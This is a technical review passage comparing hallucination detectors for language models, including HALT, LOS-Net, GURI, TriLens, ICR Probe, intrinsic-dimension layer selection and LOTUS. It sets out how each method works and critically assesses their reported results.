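Every detector in the previous section needs attention maps, but users of commercial models can see at most the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, a situation researchers call grey-box. Older grey-box detectors reduce the answer to one number, such as the mean or minimum probability of the chosen tokens. A mean doesn't show whether the low-probability tokens cluster around one name or are scattered through the text. Two newer detectors, HALT and LOS-Net, keep the probabilities in order and each train a small neural network on the sequence. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) introduced the first in *HALT*, and Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) introduced the second in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*.

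### How HALT works

At each token of the answer, HALT records 20 log-probabilities, first that of the chosen token and then those of the 19 most likely alternatives in descending order. It then computes five more numbers, including entropies calculated from probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

The table shows the five features for two consecutive tokens, simplified to four candidates per token. The candidates' probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 for the first token, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second. The model chooses the most likely candidate both times.

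| Feature | Definition | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | Mean of the recorded log-probabilities | −3.46 | −1.51 |
| Rank | Position of the chosen token among the candidates, counting from 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall entropy | Entropy over all recorded candidates | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Alternatives entropy | Entropy over the candidates without the chosen token | 1.10 | 1.01 |
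| Change in decision entropy | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for the chosen token's probability p, minus its value at the previous token | – | 0.54 |

The average log-probability is highest when all candidates are equally likely, although Shapiro and colleagues describe a high value as a sign that the probability is concentrated. In the example, it is higher for the uncertain token. The alternatives entropy barely differs between the two tokens because it leaves out the probability of the chosen token and measures only how evenly the rest is spread.

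A small network expands each token's 25 numbers to 128 and passes them to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates a running state at each token and uses learned gates to control how much of the old state to keep. HALT stacks five GRU layers and runs them in both directions, so the result for a token can depend on later tokens. This can help when, for example, an invented name looks ordinary until the next sentence.

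The GRU outputs a vector of 512 numbers for each token. HALT keeps the 15% of tokens whose vectors have the largest norm, averages them, and converts the average into a score. Leaving out the other tokens keeps them from diluting the effect of one doubtful passage. On validation data, this pooling beat a plain average by 1.8 points and a maximum by 2.4. The detector has about 5 million parameters and trains in 10 to 25 minutes on one GPU.

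### Results on ten kinds of task

The HALT paper tests its method on HUB, a benchmark it builds by reorganising four existing datasets into ten clusters of tasks. The labels come from the original datasets. In the five reasoning clusters, an answer counts as hallucinated if any step or the final result is wrong, so arithmetic slips count. HALT was trained on about 60,000 responses from only four of the ten clusters, but its settings and single threshold were chosen using validation data from all ten.

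The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage, averaging the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for correct ones. A detector that flags every answer gets an F1 of zero for correct answers. The table compares that strategy with three detectors: Lettuce, a text encoder of 150 million parameters fine-tuned on RAGTruth to mark unsupported passages; a text classifier of the same type trained on HUB's own training data; and HALT with log-probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B.

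| Cluster | In HALT's training data | Flag everything | Lettuce | Text classifier | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Yes | 34.2 | 41.5 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Data-to-text | Yes | 39.1 | 83.4 | 60.1 | 72.9 |
| Question answering | Yes | 22.7 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| Summarisation | Yes | 24.5 | 59.7 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Algorithmic | No | 24.2 | 24.2 | 43.1 | 76.8 |
| Code | No | 38.1 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 47.7 |
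| Commonsense | No | 32.0 | 41.1 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| Mathematics | No | 42.0 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 72.7 |
| Symbolic | No | 24.6 | 33.4 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| World knowledge | No | 44.5 | 44.5 | 52.8 | 76.9 |
| All answers pooled | | 32.1 | 64.0 | 61.9 | 67.0 |

HALT beat Lettuce in eight clusters and overall. It has about a thirtieth of the parameters, but that count excludes the 8-billion-parameter model needed to produce the probabilities. In three of the eight clusters, Lettuce scored the same as a detector that flags everything, probably because it had learned to check answers against a source and the tasks in those clusters don't supply one. The classifier trained on HUB is a fairer comparison. HALT beat it in every cluster, by 0.2 to 33.7 points, so the probabilities hold information that the classifier did not extract from the words.

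On the code cluster, thresholding a single number, the mean alternatives entropy, scored 66.7%, while HALT's network scored 47.7%. The smaller held-out clusters also have wide error margins of 5 to 12 points either way.

The log-probabilities for HUB come from running Llama over answers it did not write (teacher forcing). This is a realistic use, but it doesn't test whether a model's uncertainty reveals its own mistakes. To test that, Shapiro and colleagues ran HALT on Llama's own answers to five datasets that HALT had not been trained on. The AUROC was 90% on SQuAD, 65% to 66% on CoQA, HotpotQA and Movies, and 59% on XSum. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with 20 further samples, has published scores of 65% on SQuAD, 91% on CoQA and 68% on XSum. Neither method is reliably better, but HALT needs much less computation because generating the answer already produces the log-probabilities.

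### How much the sequence adds

Shapiro and colleagues argue that the order of the probabilities matters. Logistic regression on summary statistics of each answer reached a pooled macro-F1 of 43.0%, against 67.0% for HALT. This gap probably overstates the benefit of using order. Random guessing in proportion to the class frequencies scores 50.7%, so the logistic regression must have had a badly placed threshold, whatever information its inputs contained. The two methods also differ in capacity. Shuffling the tokens before training HALT would isolate the effect of order.

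A forward-only GRU scored 60.0%, seven points below the two-way version, and a transformer of similar size scored 61.8%. Response length does not explain the result, since length alone has an AUROC of 56% on HUB, compared with 72% for HALT's score.

The five engineered features summarize the raw data well. The network scored 61.6% with the 20 log-probabilities alone and 63.8% with only the five features, even though it could in principle have computed those features from the 20 log-probabilities. With both, it scored 67.0%. Recording ten candidates per token instead of 20 lowered the score only slightly, to 65.8%, while recording just one lowered it to 59.3%.

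### One recipe, eight detectors

When the procedure was repeated on eight models from 360 million to 70 billion parameters, with almost no retuning, pooled macro-F1 ranged from 59.3% to 67.0%. The paper calls these eight model families, but they belong to three: SmolLM, Llama and Qwen.

Each model had its own detector, however, which is weaker evidence of a shared signal than transferring one detector between models. Each model's probabilities contain some usable signal, but that signal may differ between models, because retraining lets the network learn a new pattern every time. Without retraining, the macro-F1 of the detector trained on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.0% to 54.0% on Qwen2.5-7B's log-probabilities, and that of the one trained on Qwen fell from 62.7% to 51% on Llama's. Random guessing gets 50.7%. Macro-F1 depends on the threshold, so some of the loss may come from a threshold that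 no longer fits rather than from worse ranking, but a user would still have to adjust the threshold.

Retraining takes computing time but no new annotation, because a new model can process the same 60,000 labelled responses under teacher forcing.

### LOS-Net and its transfer

LOS-Net starts from the full distribution over the vocabulary at each step. It sorts the probabilities and keeps the largest K, normally 1,000. Sorting makes the input the same shape for every model, whatever its vocabulary, but it discards which token each probability belongs to. The chosen token therefore needs its own encoding, which Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, an earlier version of the paper, define as

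RE = p · r · w₁ + p · w₂

Here p is the chosen token's probability, r is its rank scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and w₁ and w₂ are learned vectors. The rank is useful because a probability of 0.1 can belong to the most likely token in a flat distribution or to a lower-ranked token in a peaked one. A transformer of about 1 million parameters processes the sequence.

LOS-Net was trained on 10,000 answers per dataset, labelled by comparison with the reference answer. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, its AUROC was about 73% for both on HotpotQA without passages, 72% and 77% on questions about film roles, and 95% and 91% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Versions that had only the chosen token's probability and rank scored at least 1.5 to 5.9 points lower. Cutting K from 1,000 to 10 lowered the HotpotQA score for Mistral by one point. A copy of LOS-Net that Shapiro and colleagues retrained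 on HUB with 20 log-probabilities reached a macro-F1 of 61.3%, six points below HALT.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that LOS-Net transfers well to a new model or dataset, but only after further training on labelled answers from the target. Without that training, it did not beat simple averages of token probabilities. After ten epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning, it beat the best simple baseline in 15 of 18 transfers between models and 15 of 18 between datasets. It also beat a LOS-Net trained from scratch in 16 of 18 cases of each kind, but that version was also trained for only ten epochs instead of the usual 300.

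Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, measured direct transfer in more detail, using Gemma, Llama and Ministral models. LOS-Net's AUROC averaged about 74% on the model and dataset it was trained on, and 57% on the same dataset with a different model. LOS-Net beat a simple confidence score in only 7 of 18 such transfers. When the model stayed the same, AUROC was 69.6% for transfers between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, but 53.0% for transfers between either of those and a version of Natural Questions with passages.

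Their own detector, GURI, restores the word identities that sorting discards. LOS-Net's input is the same whether a model divides its probability between "big" and "huge" or between "big" and "small". GURI gives each candidate word a fixed random vector that identifies it, which raised the average AUROC for transfer between models to 69%. But words can also reveal the topic, so GURI may have partly learned which subjects models get wrong. Like LOS-Net, it scored only 53% when the transfer involved Natural Questions with passages. The labels are also crude, because the models had to continue to 100 tokens even after finishing their answer, and a response counted as correct if a reference answer appeared anywhere in that text.

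### Confident errors

The main objection to all these detectors, as with entropy, is that a model can be confident and wrong. If a model assigns "Sydney" the same probabilities it would assign a correct answer, HALT and LOS-Net must each score the two answers the same, however well they are trained.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge, across models and datasets. *HACK* (2025) separates these cases from errors caused by missing knowledge by checking whether the model consistently answers correctly when asked directly. If it does, a lack of knowledge cannot explain a confident wrong answer to an equivalent prompt.

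A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share c of hallucinated answers have the same probability patterns as correct ones, and a detector ranks all the others perfectly. Then

AUROC = (1 − c) × 1 + c × 0.5 = 1 − c/2

Reaching 95%, the level that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* describes as necessary for filtering with little loss, would require that no more than 10% of hallucinations be of this kind. HALT's teacher-forced setting partly avoids this problem, because Llama may assign a low probability to an answer that another model gave confidently. It doesn't help when both models share the misconception.

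More training may not solve the problem. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, took ten open-weight models and trained each to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They added small trainable components to the model and a probe on its final hidden state. They then compared the predictions with two quantities:

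accuracy = probability of the correct option

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy over the M options. If a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

On medical questions, where the training and test topics differed, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were much too high where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Models trained on arithmetic again tracked consistency on science and medical questions. Across all datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency.

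Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learn how often they are right on familiar questions, and that only the consistency signal generalises. Consistency is useful because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right, but it cannot reveal a confident error. This evidence applies only indirectly to HALT and LOS-Net, because the tested models answered multiple-choice questions and the probe used hidden states. Still, a detector that uses output probabilities has access to less of the trace than that probe had, so there is little reason to expect it to recognise confident errors on unfamiliar topics.

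### Small inputs, opaque networks

For an answer of 100 tokens, HALT's input is 2,500 numbers, and LOS-Net's is about 100,000 at its usual setting or 1,000 with K = 10. Both are far smaller than the full trace of 133 million numbers. But their classifiers have millions of fitted parameters, compared with about a thousand for the logistic regression in Lookback Lens.

HALT's inputs all have definitions, but the way the network combines them is hard to describe. Shapiro and colleagues estimated how much each input influences the score. Alternatives entropy had the most influence, followed by the log-probability of the 15th alternative, whose importance is hard to explain. The tenth-ranked input still had about 60% of the influence of the first. The estimates are absolute values, so they don't show whether high entropy raises or lowers the score. Simpler classifiers that use entropies from inside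 the model, or nine selected logit features, are somewhat easier to interpret.

HALT can take input from any model that returns its top 20 log-probabilities, without mapping heads or layers between models. The learned patterns transfer much less well than the input format. Some closed models also return log-probabilities. Using ten per token from GPT-4.1, Goldshtein and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 67.4% for LOS-Net and 71.8% for GURI, each trained on that model's answers. However, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user notes that log-probabilities are not supported for reasoning output and reports getting an empty list when requesting answers in a fixed data format.

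## Uncertainty measured layer by layer

HALT and LOS-Net use only the output probabilities from the last layer. If a model is split between two answers in its middle layers but favors one by the last, those probabilities may not reveal the earlier uncertainty. The logit lens makes the earlier layers' predictions visible, and *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect hallucinations from three entropies per layer.

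### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the hidden state at an earlier layer and applies the two operations that normally follow the last one:

lens(z) = softmax(W · norm(z))

Here z is the state, norm rescales it to a standard size and W is the matrix that produces the logits. The result is a full next-token distribution, as if the model had to answer at that layer, whose entropy can be computed. For "The capital of Australia is", that entropy might fall from 1.28 nats at layer 20 to 0.17 at layer 32 as probability concentrates on one city.

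Training rewards only the prediction of the last layer, so earlier states may not make sense when the lens decodes them. As *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and information that the model uses later may not appear among the top tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in more than half the layers of two older models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read. The tuned lens reduces such errors by fitting a correction for each layer. With the plain lens, low entropy in an early layer may mean only that the lens has returned the input token.

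Before TriLens, *Entropy-Lens* (2025) followed entropy through the layers to characterise how models compute, and *LLM Microscope* (2025) combined this entropy with other lens measurements, such as the rank of the next token, to study whether answers are correct. TriLens also measures the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately.

### The earlier ICR Probe

Yang and colleagues chose ICR Probe as their main point of comparison. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, designed it to track how each layer changes the hidden state. For every token and layer, the calculation has four steps:

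1. Subtract the previous layer's hidden state from the current one to get the update.
2. Measure how far the update points towards the hidden state of each token in the text, and turn the results into a distribution with softmax.
3. Average the attention scores of all heads into a second distribution over the same tokens.
4. Keep the 20 tokens with the most attention and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ.

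Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the update came mainly from attention, and a high score as a sign that it came mainly from the feed-forward part. This interpretation is uncertain because a head writes a transformed version of the states it attends to, so an update that comes entirely from attention can still point away from them. In a test on Gemma-2-9B, replacing the attention distribution with a uniform one lowered the AUROC only from 80–84% to 77–80%. Most of the signal therefore comes from how concentrated the update is, regardless of the attention weights.

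ICR Probe averages over tokens to get one number per layer, or 28 to 42 per answer, and feeds these numbers into a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. Its AUROC ranged from 73% to 84% across three models and four datasets. It beat the other detectors in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations and lost to SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state classifier, in the other two, both on TriviaQA.

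Zhang and colleagues also trained the probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. With Gemma-2, scores fell by an average of 8.6 points, compared with 10.2 for SAPLMA, and every transfer scored at least 66%. With Llama-3-8B, transfers averaged 69%, compared with 76% when the probe was tested on the dataset it was trained on. Transfers to TriviaQA, the only dataset that certainly comes without a passage, scored lowest. They reached 57%, 59% and 63%, although the paper reports that all transfers scored above 60%.

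### Three readings per layer

Each layer adds an attention output a and a feed-forward output m to the residual stream. TriLens puts a, m and the updated stream x through the logit lens and records the entropy H of each resulting distribution:

H(lens(a)), H(lens(m)), H(lens(x))

This gives 84 numbers for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, 96 for the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and 126 for the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B.

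The reasoning starts from the fact that attention copies from the text while the feed-forward part recalls what the model learned in training. When an answer is supported, both often favour the same token, because the text and the model's memory both point to it. All three distributions should then sharpen together with depth. When the answer is wrong, the text and the model's memory may still favour the correct token, and the entropies may stay high or rise again in later layers.

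The rescaling step discards the lengths of a and m, so an attention output that barely changes the residual stream can give as confident a distribution as one that dominates it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat these distributions as showing which tokens one component promotes, not as predictions of the next token.

Computing these compact features takes more work than their number suggests. For Llama-3-8B, each reading multiplies a vector of 4,096 entries by a matrix with 128,000 rows, which takes about 0.5 billion multiplications. The 96 readings need about 50 billion, roughly six times as many as the model needs to process one token. This hardly matters if the detector reads one position per answer, but the added computation would be large if it read every token.

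### Results and controls

Yang and colleagues tested the three models on HaluEval-QA, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They sampled up to 10,000 examples per dataset, half correct and half hallucinated, trained on 80% of them and averaged the results over five random seeds. The main version of TriLens uses the same kind of network as ICR Probe. The table gives AUROC in percent and includes a linear version, which replaces the network with logistic regression.

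| Model | Dataset | SAPLMA | ICR Probe | TriLens, linear | TriLens, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | HaluEval | 81.2 | 84.4 | 89.6 | 92.8 |
| | SQuAD 2.0 | 74.1 | 81.4 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| | HotpotQA | 83.3 | 84.1 | 92.0 | 94.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 77.7 | 80.0 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaluEval | 77.3 | 80.8 | 86.0 | 90.5 |
| | SQuAD 2.0 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| | HotpotQA | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.5 | 92.4 |
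| | TriviaQA | 83.0 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | HaluEval | 73.2 | 76.7 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| | SQuAD 2.0 | 70.4 | 75.7 | 88.1 | 91.7 |
| | HotpotQA | 77.7 | 79.1 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 75.9 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 88.6 |

TriLens beat ICR Probe in all 12 combinations, by 12.1 points on average, and had the highest score in 11. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA scored 83.0% and TriLens 81.0%. The linear version also beat ICR Probe in all 12, though by only 0.3 points in that combination.

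Yang and colleagues describe all the baseline scores as their own runs, but the four ICR Probe scores for Gemma-2 match, to four decimal places, those that Zhang and colleagues had published. One of those published scores is for the original SQuAD, not SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions. A new run on different data would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so the 12.1-point lead probably rests partly on comparing results from different examples.

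The controls in the TriLens study don't depend on those figures. Yang and colleagues tested whether TriLens outperforms ICR Probe only because it has three times as many inputs. Giving the linear version three copies of the residual-stream entropies left its average at 81.4%, while giving it the three different entropies raised the average to 87.8%. They also used principal component analysis to reduce each layer's three entropies to one value. With the network, this version averaged 85.3% and still beat ICR Probe in 11 of the 12 combinations.

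In that second control, however, the full TriLens network averaged only 86.9%, four points below its average in the main results and slightly below the linear version. The paper doesn't explain the difference. At 86.9%, its lead over ICR Probe would be about 8 points.

The next table shows how much each reading contributes, averaged over the 12 combinations. The disagreement term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention and feed-forward distributions.

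| Features | Numbers per layer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1 | 86.8 |
| Residual stream and feed-forward | 2 | 89.3 |
| Residual stream and attention | 2 | 89.7 |
| All three | 3 | 90.9 |
| All three and disagreement | 4 | 91.1 |

Each added entropy improved the score in every combination, but the residual stream alone accounts for about two thirds of the lead over ICR Probe. Measuring the two parts of a layer separately matters even less. When Yang and colleagues replaced the two separate entropies with the entropy of the sum a + m, the linear version scored 86.0%, 1.8 points below the full set.

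The disagreement term added 0.1 points on average and never more than 0.6. This is surprising, because entropy doesn't depend on which token is most likely. If attention gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 and the feed-forward part gives "Sydney" 0.97, both entropies are as low as if they agreed. Either such conflicts already show up in the other entropies, or they don't distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones. A term that compares each layer's distribution with the final one, borrowed from the decoding method DoLa, was no more useful. On Llama-3-8B it scored between 76% and 89% by itself, and adding it to TriLens changed the average by less than 0.1 points.

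### Whose uncertainty does the entropy measure?

Yang and colleagues used teacher forcing to run each model over finished text. They took the correct and incorrect examples for HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 from the datasets, so the model being measured did not write those answers. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, they state only that a fixed procedure produced the examples.

A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so its traces for a correct and a false answer to the same question can differ only from the first answer token onward. At the last answer token, the lens shows the model's predictions for what comes after "Sydney", so the entropy there measures uncertainty about the next token, not about the choice between "Sydney" and "Canberra".

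The entropy in these tests is therefore closer to a model's reaction to text it is given than to its doubt about text it is writing. This fits the paper's explanation that the model recalls the true token while the supplied text forces a wrong one. Such a signal could help a small proxy model check another model's answers. It is weaker evidence that a model's internal uncertainty reveals its own mistakes, because a model that has just written "Sydney" itself may have no such conflict.

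The supplied examples also allow shortcuts. SQuAD 2.0 labels record whether the passage answers the question, so a detector can score well by recognising unanswerable questions, without judging any answer. In HaluEval, false answers may differ from correct ones in length or wording.

In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga measured the model just before it answered. They gave it a statement, told it to answer only "True" or "False", and used the logit lens to track six groups of words across the layers: true, yes, correct, false, no and incorrect. This gives up to 192 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a classifier to predict whether the statement was true, and always tested it on a topic left out of its training data.

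| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict | 50.8% | 90.0% |
| Classifier on hidden states | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Classifier on word groups | 73.9% | 90.7% |

For the 1-billion-parameter model, whose verdicts were no better than guessing, the intermediate layers held a good deal of information that the output did not. For the larger model, they added less than one point of accuracy. When the model's verdict was wrong, the gap between the "true" and "false" groups tended to be narrower and less stable, which supports the idea of internal hesitation. However, giving a verdict is a much simpler task than writing an answer.

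In *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "confused" hallucinations, where the internal states are unstable, from "stubborn" ones, where the layers converge too early. A stubborn error would have low entropy through much of the model, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues expect. A classifier that has every layer's entropy might detect it if correct answers take longer to converge, but the average entropy over layers would probably not reveal it.

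### The best layer depends on the task

Yang and colleagues also tested each layer's residual-stream entropy by itself. The table shows the best layer (counting from 0) and its AUROC for each combination.

| Model | Last layer | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 21 (63%) | 4 (73%) | 27 (76%) | 27 (72%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 31 | 10 (73%) | 11 (75%) | 31 (86%) | 31 (83%) |
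| Gemma-2-9B | 41 | 1 (70%) | 2 (75%) | 40 (79%) | 40 (80%) |

The authors suggest that the signal appears in earlier layers when the model can draw on a passage and in later layers when it must rely on memory. HotpotQA doesn't fit this well, because they class it as passage-based, yet its best layers match those of TriviaQA. The results in the table divide more neatly by how the examples were made, since the early and middle peaks all belong to the two datasets that supplied their own correct and incorrect examples.

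The peaks at layers 1 and 2 of Gemma-2 are especially hard to attribute to doubt about a fact. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and decode output tokens, so at these layers the lens probably returns mostly the token just read. The entropy would then depend on which token ends the answer, much like the first-layer attention entropy that Aiersilan measured.

On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, by contrast, the best layer is the last or next to last, where the lens gives almost the ordinary output distribution. With Llama-3-8B, the last layer's entropy alone scored 86% on HotpotQA, seven points above ICR Probe, and using all 96 numbers raised the score to 94%. A baseline in the study that averages output entropy over the whole answer scored only 67% on the same data, so the choice of token position, which Yang and colleagues describe only as a fixed rule, must matter a great deal.

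The most informative layer also depends on the feature. For Qwen2.5-7B on HaluEval, the best single layer was 21 for the TriLens entropy and 11 for the ICR score. When Zhang and colleagues removed a third of Gemma-2's layers from ICR Probe, performance fell most without the middle layers on three datasets and without the deepest layers on HaluEval.

TriLens still worked when trained on one dataset and tested on another, even though the signal can peak at layer 2 in one dataset and layer 40 in another. In these tests by Yang and colleagues, its AUROC averaged 84.8%, six points below the 90.7% it reached on the training datasets. The lowest score was 79.2%, from TriviaQA to SQuAD 2.0. From SQuAD 2.0 to HotpotQA, where the best single layers are far apart, it reached 90.1%. Neighbouring layers carry overlapping information, so the classifier need not depend on the single best one. A single classifier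 trained on all four datasets came within 1.4 points of the four separate ones.

ICR Probe averaged 73.8% in the same transfer comparison. Its 82.5% average on the training datasets equals the average of its published scores for Gemma-2 alone, while the TriLens figure is close to the average for all three models. The two figures may therefore not cover the same models.

All four datasets contain short English questions and answers, and their examples may share some shortcuts, so good transfer among them doesn't show that the detector would work on summaries or long answers. The study doesn't test transfer between models, and a classifier trained on one model could not be used directly on another with a different number of layers, because the number of inputs would change.

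### Choosing a layer by intrinsic dimension

A probe on raw hidden states usually requires choosing one layer, and *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without labels. TriLens and ICR Probe avoid the choice by using all layers. LOTUS, a method based on tensor decomposition, uses a fixed window of layers.

Their rule uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions a set of points really needs. A curled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two. At each layer, the hidden states of thousands of answers form a cloud of points. For each point, the method divides the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the intrinsic dimension is d, the share of points whose ratio exceeds μ is

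μ^(−d)

The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and only 1.04 in twenty, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

In most of the models and datasets tested, intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers and often rose to a higher peak near the output. The authors hypothesise that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one reflects the wording of the next token. They therefore use the first peak, but skip it if the dimension rises steadily over the next w layers and ends above it. For example, if w is 3 and the values are 10, 14, 13, 15, 17, 16, 15 and 20, the rule skips the peak at 14 because the next three values rise steadily from 13 to 17. It then selects 17, even though 20 is higher, because the three values after 17 fall before they rise.

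The experiments used the models' own answers, which are a better test of errors the models make themselves than supplied text is. An exact match with the reference counted as correct, and a model judge labelled the other answers. A separate model labelled the summaries. The table compares probes on layers chosen by four rules, with w set to 7. It gives average AUROC in percent over five question-answering and two summarisation datasets. Curvature measures how sharply the hidden states change direction from one token to the next.

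| Layer chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Mistral-7B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Mistral-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 72.5 | 85.3 | 60.8 | 77.1 |
| Lowest validation loss | 72.5 | 84.6 | 59.1 | 71.2 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 68.4 | 80.7 | 60.0 | 73.4 |
| Lowest curvature | 69.7 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 74.1 |

The first-peak rule clearly beats taking the highest dimension. On questions, it is barely ahead of validation loss overall and slightly behind with Llama-3.2-1B. The validation-loss method trains a probe at every layer and keeps the one with the smallest error on held-out labels. The first-peak rule's advantage is larger on summaries, especially with Mistral, though 61% for Llama is a weak result under any rule.

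Changing the token position had a much larger effect. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, repeating or contradicting itself until it reached the length limit. When Wang, Cao and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of the first sentence instead of the last token, Llama's average on questions rose from 72.5% to 87.5%. Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence, gained less than two points.

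The rule solves only the part of the transfer problem that involves finding a promising layer for a new dataset, which it can do from unlabelled answers in about ten seconds for all 32 layers. Wang, Cao and colleagues trained a new probe for every dataset and did not test any probe on a different dataset. If the peak moves from layer 14 to layer 18, a probe fitted at layer 14 may not work at layer 18, because the same entry of the hidden state can mean something different there. The probe also takes the whole hidden state as input, which is 4,096 numbers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the detector is not compact even when the layer is well chosen.

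## Hidden states compressed by tensor decomposition

LOTUS, a detector introduced by Sharma and colleagues, summarises nine layers of a language model in 896 numbers. A probe on a single layer takes thousands of numbers as input and ignores the rest of the model. LOTUS computes the 896 numbers without hallucination labels, which only its final classifier needs.

### Removing the token axis

The hidden states of one answer form a tensor, here a block of numbers with three axes: layers, tokens and the entries of each state. LOTUS keeps only layers 15 to 23, counting from 0, for every model and dataset.

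To remove the token axis, LOTUS summarises each entry of each layer over the tokens in three ways:

1. the maximum
2. the 95th and 5th percentiles
3. the 95th and 5th percentiles of the change from one layer to the next

Suppose one entry is 3.0 at a single token and 0.2 at the other 39. Its maximum is 3.0, but its 95th percentile is 0.2 because an isolated peak doesn't affect the percentile. If the entry is 3.0 at four tokens, both values are 3.0. The two hardly differ in short answers, because with 20 tokens or fewer the usual percentile formula gives a value between the two highest. That may be why the percentiles add so little. The maximum alone, compressed to 320 numbers, scored within 0.9 points of the full set in every test.

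These summaries discard the order of the tokens. Sharma and colleagues tried to restore some of it by dividing each answer into two, four or eight consecutive segments. This raised AUROC by at most 0.4 points, even with 7,168 features.

Each summary is now a table with one row per layer. The percentile tables are twice as wide because they hold two values per entry. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the sizes are:

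| Summary | Rows × columns | Numbers | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 9 × 4,096 | 36,864 | 5 × 64 = 320 |
| Percentiles | 9 × 8,192 | 73,728 | 5 × 64 = 320 |
| Change between layers | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 4 × 64 = 256 |
| Total | | 176,128 | 896 |

Before the projection, LOTUS subtracts the median from each value, divides by a measure of spread and cuts off extreme values. Otherwise, a few very large values in the residual stream would dominate the result.

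### The Tucker-2 projection

The last column of the table comes from a Tucker-2 decomposition, which compresses rows and columns separately. It multiplies each summary X by a small matrix on either side:

G = U_Lᵀ X U_F

U_L holds five sets of weights over the nine layers, and U_F holds 64 sets of weights over the entries. The resulting core, G, has 5 × 64 numbers. Each answer has its own core, but all answers share U_L and U_F, so the cores are in a common coordinate system.

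Here is a summary with two layers and three entries:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Layer B | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose U_L has one set of layer weights, 0.6 and 0.8. Weighting and adding the rows gives (7.8, 6.4, 5.0). Suppose U_F has two sets of entry weights, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Applying them gives 7.8 × 0.8 + 6.4 × 0.6 = 10.08 and 5.0, which reduces the original six numbers to two. The squares of the original six add up to 127 and those of the two new ones to 126.6, so the compression loses very little.

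The fitting procedure looks for weights that preserve as much of this total as possible over all training answers:

maximise Σ ‖U_Lᵀ X U_F‖², with U_LᵀU_L = I and U_FᵀU_F = I

The double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. The two conditions make the sets of weights perpendicular and of length one, so the method can't raise the total just by using larger weights. Sharma and colleagues solve the problem approximately by taking the leading eigenvectors of ΣXXᵀ for the layers and of ΣXᵀX for the entries.

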